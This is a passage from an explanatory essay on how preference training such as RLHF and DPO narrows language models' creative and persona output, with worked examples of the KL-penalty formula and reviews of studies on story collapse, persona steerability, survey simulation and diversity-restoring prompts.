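As the earlier arithmetic showed, RLHF and DPO can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty. The reason lies in the balance they strike between reward and the KL penalty, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* writes as maximizing

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the model being trained, x is the prompt, y is a response and r is the reward. In this notation a *larger* β means a weaker penalty, the reverse of the convention used earlier for Ouyang and colleagues' recipe. π_base is the model at the start of reward training, which in practice has usually been through SFT.

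At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. That requires r(x, y) − (1/β) log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) to have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a story in a wry voice or an earnest one, and the earnest voice gets 0.1 more reward. Under the standard reward model, raters would then choose the earnest voice only 52.5 percent of the time. At β = 10, the trained model uses the earnest voice in 73 percent of stories, and at β = 50, in 99.3 percent. Even if the wry voice had started ten times as common, training at β = 50 would leave the earnest voice ahead by about 15 to 1.

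The KL penalty therefore slows the loss of variety without preventing it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss to the penalty itself. The penalty pushes the model both to spread probability widely and to favor text that the starting model was already likely to produce, and a single setting controls both effects. The paper proposes controlling them separately, so that developers can increase variety without also pulling the model harder toward its starting point.

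The formula amplifies differences in reward, so it has little effect where rewards are equal. This probably explains why the OLMo models that went straight to RL kept their variety in stories. They were trained without a KL penalty, which makes β infinite in the formula and leaves only the highest-scoring responses. But Karouzos and colleagues note that the rewards contained no signal about creative writing. Two stories that earn the same reward keep their original proportions at any β.

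### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias, connect it to established findings in cognitive psychology, and report finding it in preference datasets. Raters tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the responses were matched for correctness. A more accurate reward model would not fix this, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more closely.

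Suppose this bias adds a small bonus for familiarity, α log π_base(y|x), to the reward, and the stories are otherwise equally good. The formula then raises each story's original probability to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, the power is 2, and a 60–40 split between two stories becomes 69–31. At β = 50, the power is 6, and the split becomes 92–8. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole stories and becomes part of the model.

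It is less clear how much typicality bias contributed to the OLMo results. Some of the Instruct model's preference data came from the judgments of a GPT model rather than a person. The GPT model may well have picked up the same bias from its training on human preferences, but that is a further assumption.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Typicality bias also has trouble explaining the most striking example of default collapse. Sil Hamilton returned to the subject with David Mimno in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), which collected 20,000 stories from four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The prompts were open-ended, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent.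 More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

These words are not especially common in human fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and "Elara," another of the 11 words, was almost absent from the novels. The words were also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3's base model. A bias toward typical writing should favor common names and settings, so it can't explain on its own why the models use these words so often.

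Hamilton and Mimno then searched the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0 percent of the SFT stories, 8.0 percent of the DPO stories and 10.9 percent of the RL stories. A model that reproduced these frequencies would write about lighthouses only occasionally. The share could be higher among answers to open requests, since the percentages cover stories written for every kind of request, including fan fiction about existing characters. Even so, frequency in the data does not explain why these words dominate.

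Amplification by reward could explain the size of the effect. Going from 3 percent of stories to 88 percent multiplies the odds by about 240. At β = 50, the formula produces that increase from a reward gap of 0.11. This is only a rough illustration, since the 88 percent comes from four different models and the gap is unknown. The explanation also requires the preference data to favor lighthouse stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether it does. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on those pairs would not obviously make lighthouses more common.

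Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that the lighthouse keeper is what remains. They did not test this explanation. It could account for the missing fan fiction, but it doesn't explain why the stories are set in a lighthouse, since a farm or a railway station would be just as safe. It also doesn't explain why models from four organizations use so many of the same words. Developers often train models on text written by other models, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 3, so Elias may have spread from one model to the next, though that wouldn't explain where he first came from.

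## Whether aligned models can still write as someone else

Repetitive lighthouse stories show what models write when nobody specifies an author. Hamilton's larger claim was that aligned models can't write as different authors even when asked. Testing that claim requires several stories for each requested author.

### Varied stories and varied authors

Suppose we ask a model for ten stories by each of fifty authors and score every story on some feature of style, such as sarcasm. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

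total variance = variance between authors + average variance within each author.

The between-author part reflects how much the authors' average scores differ, and the within-author part reflects how much each author's ten stories differ from each other.

| | Between authors | Within authors | Total | Share due to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

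Model B's stories differ a great deal, but the differences depend little on who it was asked to write as. Pooling each model's stories hides this, because the two models then look equally varied.

With n stories per author, the variance among the authors' average scores is the between-author variance plus 1/n of the within-author variance. With ten stories each, that gives 6.4 for Model A and 1.9 for Model B, so the two models are easy to tell apart. With one story each, as in Hamilton's experiment, it gives 10 for both. Pooling the stories by label doesn't show whether a particular combination of labels produced a distinct author.

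A large between-author share isn't enough for good steering either. A model that turned every sailor into the same pirate would score well.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement on short pieces of writing. They invented 1,144 people, each described by 26 attributes, and had eight post-trained models write three self-introductions as each person. Depending on the model, the requested person accounted for 17 to 51 percent of the variation, averaged over seven linguistic features. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, which resembles Model B, had the lowest figure. Its introductions were the most complex, but 83 percent of their variation was between samples of the same person. Qwen3-4B had the highest figure, partly because it wrote to a rigid template.

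The share of variance that the persona explains depends heavily on the task. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and repeated runs explained only about 7 percent. But those personas differed in intensity, and giving an intense character a high score is much easier than writing three introductions that sound like one person.

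Models do respond to requests for a persona. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had supposedly written a social media post or comment. It was right 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are "unable" to take on perspectives. However, the classifier may have relied on subject matter, such as a nurse's mentions of the ward, so the result doesn't show that the writing style changed too.

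### Training a model out of a perspective

All of these models had already been through alignment training, so the results can't show whether that training made them harder to steer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested this directly by training models toward a single perspective. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that express opposite sides of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each of the twelve sides, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

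Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt specified no perspective. With more training, they also became harder to steer with a prompt that described one side as a principle and told the model to answer by it. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer when prompted with each side in turn. When steering failed, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever principle the prompt described. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

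A model could fail this test because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but doesn't give that answer when steered. To find out which, the researchers showed the models the same questions and asked only which answer expressed the view. In most cases where a model had failed the test, it also couldn't identify the right answer.

The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the fully trained copies of Llama 3.1 on the identification questions. These copies had scored near zero on both tests. After the fine-tuning, both scores rose to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. A few updates are unlikely to teach a model from scratch what collectivism involves, so the original training had probably made that knowledge inaccessible without erasing it. But Dierking and colleagues note that the steering and identification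 prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice on a closely related task.

The experiment shows that one-sided training can destroy steerability, but not that ordinary alignment training does, since developers normally train toward many goals at once. Before the one-sided training, the models were highly steerable toward both sides, including GPT-4.1 mini, which was already an aligned assistant. That counts against the strong form of Hamilton's claim, at least for simple value judgments.

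Multiple-choice questions are also very different from writing fiction. When the researchers asked the models to answer in their own words, steerability declined later in training than it did with multiple choice. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, though further training weakened this ability too. Nobody tested whether the models could write a story as a committed collectivist, which would demand much more than either task.

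### "Lazy" poets

Hamilton has since moved away from the word "unable." For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), Matthews and Hamilton collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Nineteen models wrote them, which reduced the risk that one wording would shape the results.

The poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, and Ministral models opened 16.8 percent of theirs with "in twilight's hush." The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs made up between 30.7 and 49.8 percent of each model's rhymes, compared with 11.87 percent in a collection of 1,442 human poems.

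That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Each model wrote about fifty times as many poems as the human collection contains. In a small collection most rhymes appear only once or twice, so the top 1 percent can't make up much of the total. Using only 1,442 poems from each model would be a fairer test. The human poems were also published work, which Matthews and Hamilton expected to be unusually inventive.

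Yet each model also had a long tail of rarer words and rhymes. Even Qwen3-4B, which had the smallest range, used 9,817 different rhyming pairs in lines no more than two apart, and Gemma 3 27B used 20,077. Matthews and Hamilton concluded that models "can produce diverse content, yet they avoid doing so," and called this laziness. But low probability can explain the result without attributing a motive to the models, since improbable rhymes appear only in very large samples.

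This substantially revises the 2024 claim. A model that produces a rhyme once in ten thousand poems is able to produce it, but a user may not be able to get that rhyme by asking. Matthews and Hamilton never requested poems by a particular kind of author, so they measured default collapse without testing steerability. The rare words also include errors, such as "unwavsystem," which OLMo apparently produced in place of "unwav'ring."

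### Models in place of survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, so steerability matters to them. Hamilton warned them that gpt-3.5-turbo might be worse at this than older models.

Some of the early enthusiasm came from work on a base model. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the answers of American survey respondents into short first-person biographies. They gave each biography to davinci, the GPT-3 base model, and had it complete a sentence about how the person had voted. The predicted votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 for the 2012 presidential election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. But the biographies included party and ideology, which predict most people's votes. Among independents, the correlations were only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. Argyle and colleagues claimed that the method worked for groups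 and didn't expect it to reproduce individuals.

Another of their tests, which comes close to measuring implied authors, showed that a base model could convey something about a supposed author in four words. They had davinci list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as people of different political views would, and showed the lists to human readers. The readers correctly guessed whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for lists by real people and 33 percent by chance.

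Aligned models did worse in a later study, though on a different test. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, with those of four models prompted to answer as members of the same groups. All four models, which included gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from either GPT model typically covered only three.

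The models did respond to the labels, but sometimes with a caricature, as an outsider might. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, GPT-4 said it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border.

Alignment may not be the only cause of the flattening. One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data stripped of moralizing responses, and its answers were flat too, though it was still an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. Wang and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which they think rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. That explanation doesn't work as stated, because a model minimizes the loss by matching the proportions in its data. If 70 percent of people answer yes, the best prediction is a 70 percent chance of yes, not 100 percent.

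The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support this objection. Before fine-tuning, three of their models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Fine-tuning with the same kind of loss brought the ratio close to 1.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 detailed personas based on real people and compared its predictions with those people's answers to 133 questions. The model's average answer to each question tracked the human average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.774. After the researchers subtracted those averages, its predictions barely tracked individuals' answers. In one dataset, models recovered about a third of the differences in how people answered overall, but only a tenth of the differences specific to a person and a question. The personas may have lacked the necessary information, or the model may have failed to use it, and the same doubt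 applies to Hamilton's short labels.

A simulated population can also match how often people give each answer to every question while containing no realistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by measuring how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a baseline that drew each answer separately from the human frequencies. The baseline had the advantage of using the human data. But it ignored every connection between one person's answers, and a model that could imitate individuals ought to benefit from those connections.

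Xiao and colleagues found exaggeration as well as flattening. In the models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully, characters high and low in a trait scored more than six standard deviations apart on a personality questionnaire, while human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. Extra training for role-play didn't solve the problem, and it reduced the share of the human range covered by one Llama model's characters from 47 percent to 16 percent.

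Longer descriptions don't reliably help either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), simulated people became more alike as the researchers added attributes, and simple personas predicted advertising engagement better than elaborate ones. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with personas did better on questions that divide people than on questions where most people agree, while models without personas did better on the questions where most people agree.

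Even realistic simulated answers may mislead an experimenter. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the models' answers resembled human ones was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the effect of an experimental treatment.

Hamilton was right to advise caution, but how aligned models compare with older ones remains unsettled, because Argyle and colleagues' base model and the later aligned models were given different tests. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because such models don't reliably follow an instruction to play a character. A study could include them by using Argyle and colleagues' method, in which the model continues a first-person biography and needs no instruction.

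### Getting the variety back

Developers could preserve some variety during training. Dierking and colleagues propose that they specify how often each perspective should appear and penalize the model for departing from that target. In the best solution, the probability of each perspective is proportional to

p^(1−α) × q^α,

where p is its probability under ordinary RLHF, q is the target and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the target. Suppose RLHF alone would produce a 99–1 split and the target is 50–50. With α = 0.5, the result is about 91–9. The researchers have tried a practical version in only two settings.

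*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to give good but different answers under numbered roles, with prompts such as "You are role 3." Across 100 replies to "Name a shade of blue," the trained model named 40 shades, up from 18 before training. The training makes variety depend on the prompt, which is part of steerability. But a role number doesn't describe anyone, so the model hasn't learned to write as a particular kind of person.

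Most users can only change the prompt. Raising the temperature did little for GPT-4 in Wang and colleagues' tests. At 1.4, the text became incoherent while still varying less in meaning than human responses. Replacing a group label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre worked better, often bringing the answers closer to those of real group members. Wang and colleagues suggest that names are more closely associated than group labels with people's own writing online.

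In verbalized sampling, the method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several responses at once, with a probability for each. A typical prompt requests five stories and may limit them to those with a probability below 0.10. If a model gives the most typical response to any request, it will answer a request for one story with the most typical story, but a request for a whole distribution should produce a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request.

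In one example, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye." Three direct requests all produced stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses during a set.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. Human raters found a modest improvement for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their average rating of story pairs rose from 2.74 with direct prompting to 3.06 with the method. Asking for a list without probabilities gave 2.76.

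Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of one 70-billion-parameter model's poems at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 percent with direct prompting and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. A user could therefore still recover much of the variety missing from the model's ordinary answers by changing the prompt.

The probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many correct answers, against a prompt that just asked for all of them. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to that prompt raised the share of correct answers found from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o.

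These tests mostly concern default collapse, since the prompts don't name an author. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing steerability when they simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. Each model played the potential donor, using a real participant's persona. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the human one, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. A similar spread doesn't show that a model imitated each person accurately, because it could produce the right mix of large and small donations but assign them to the wrong donors.
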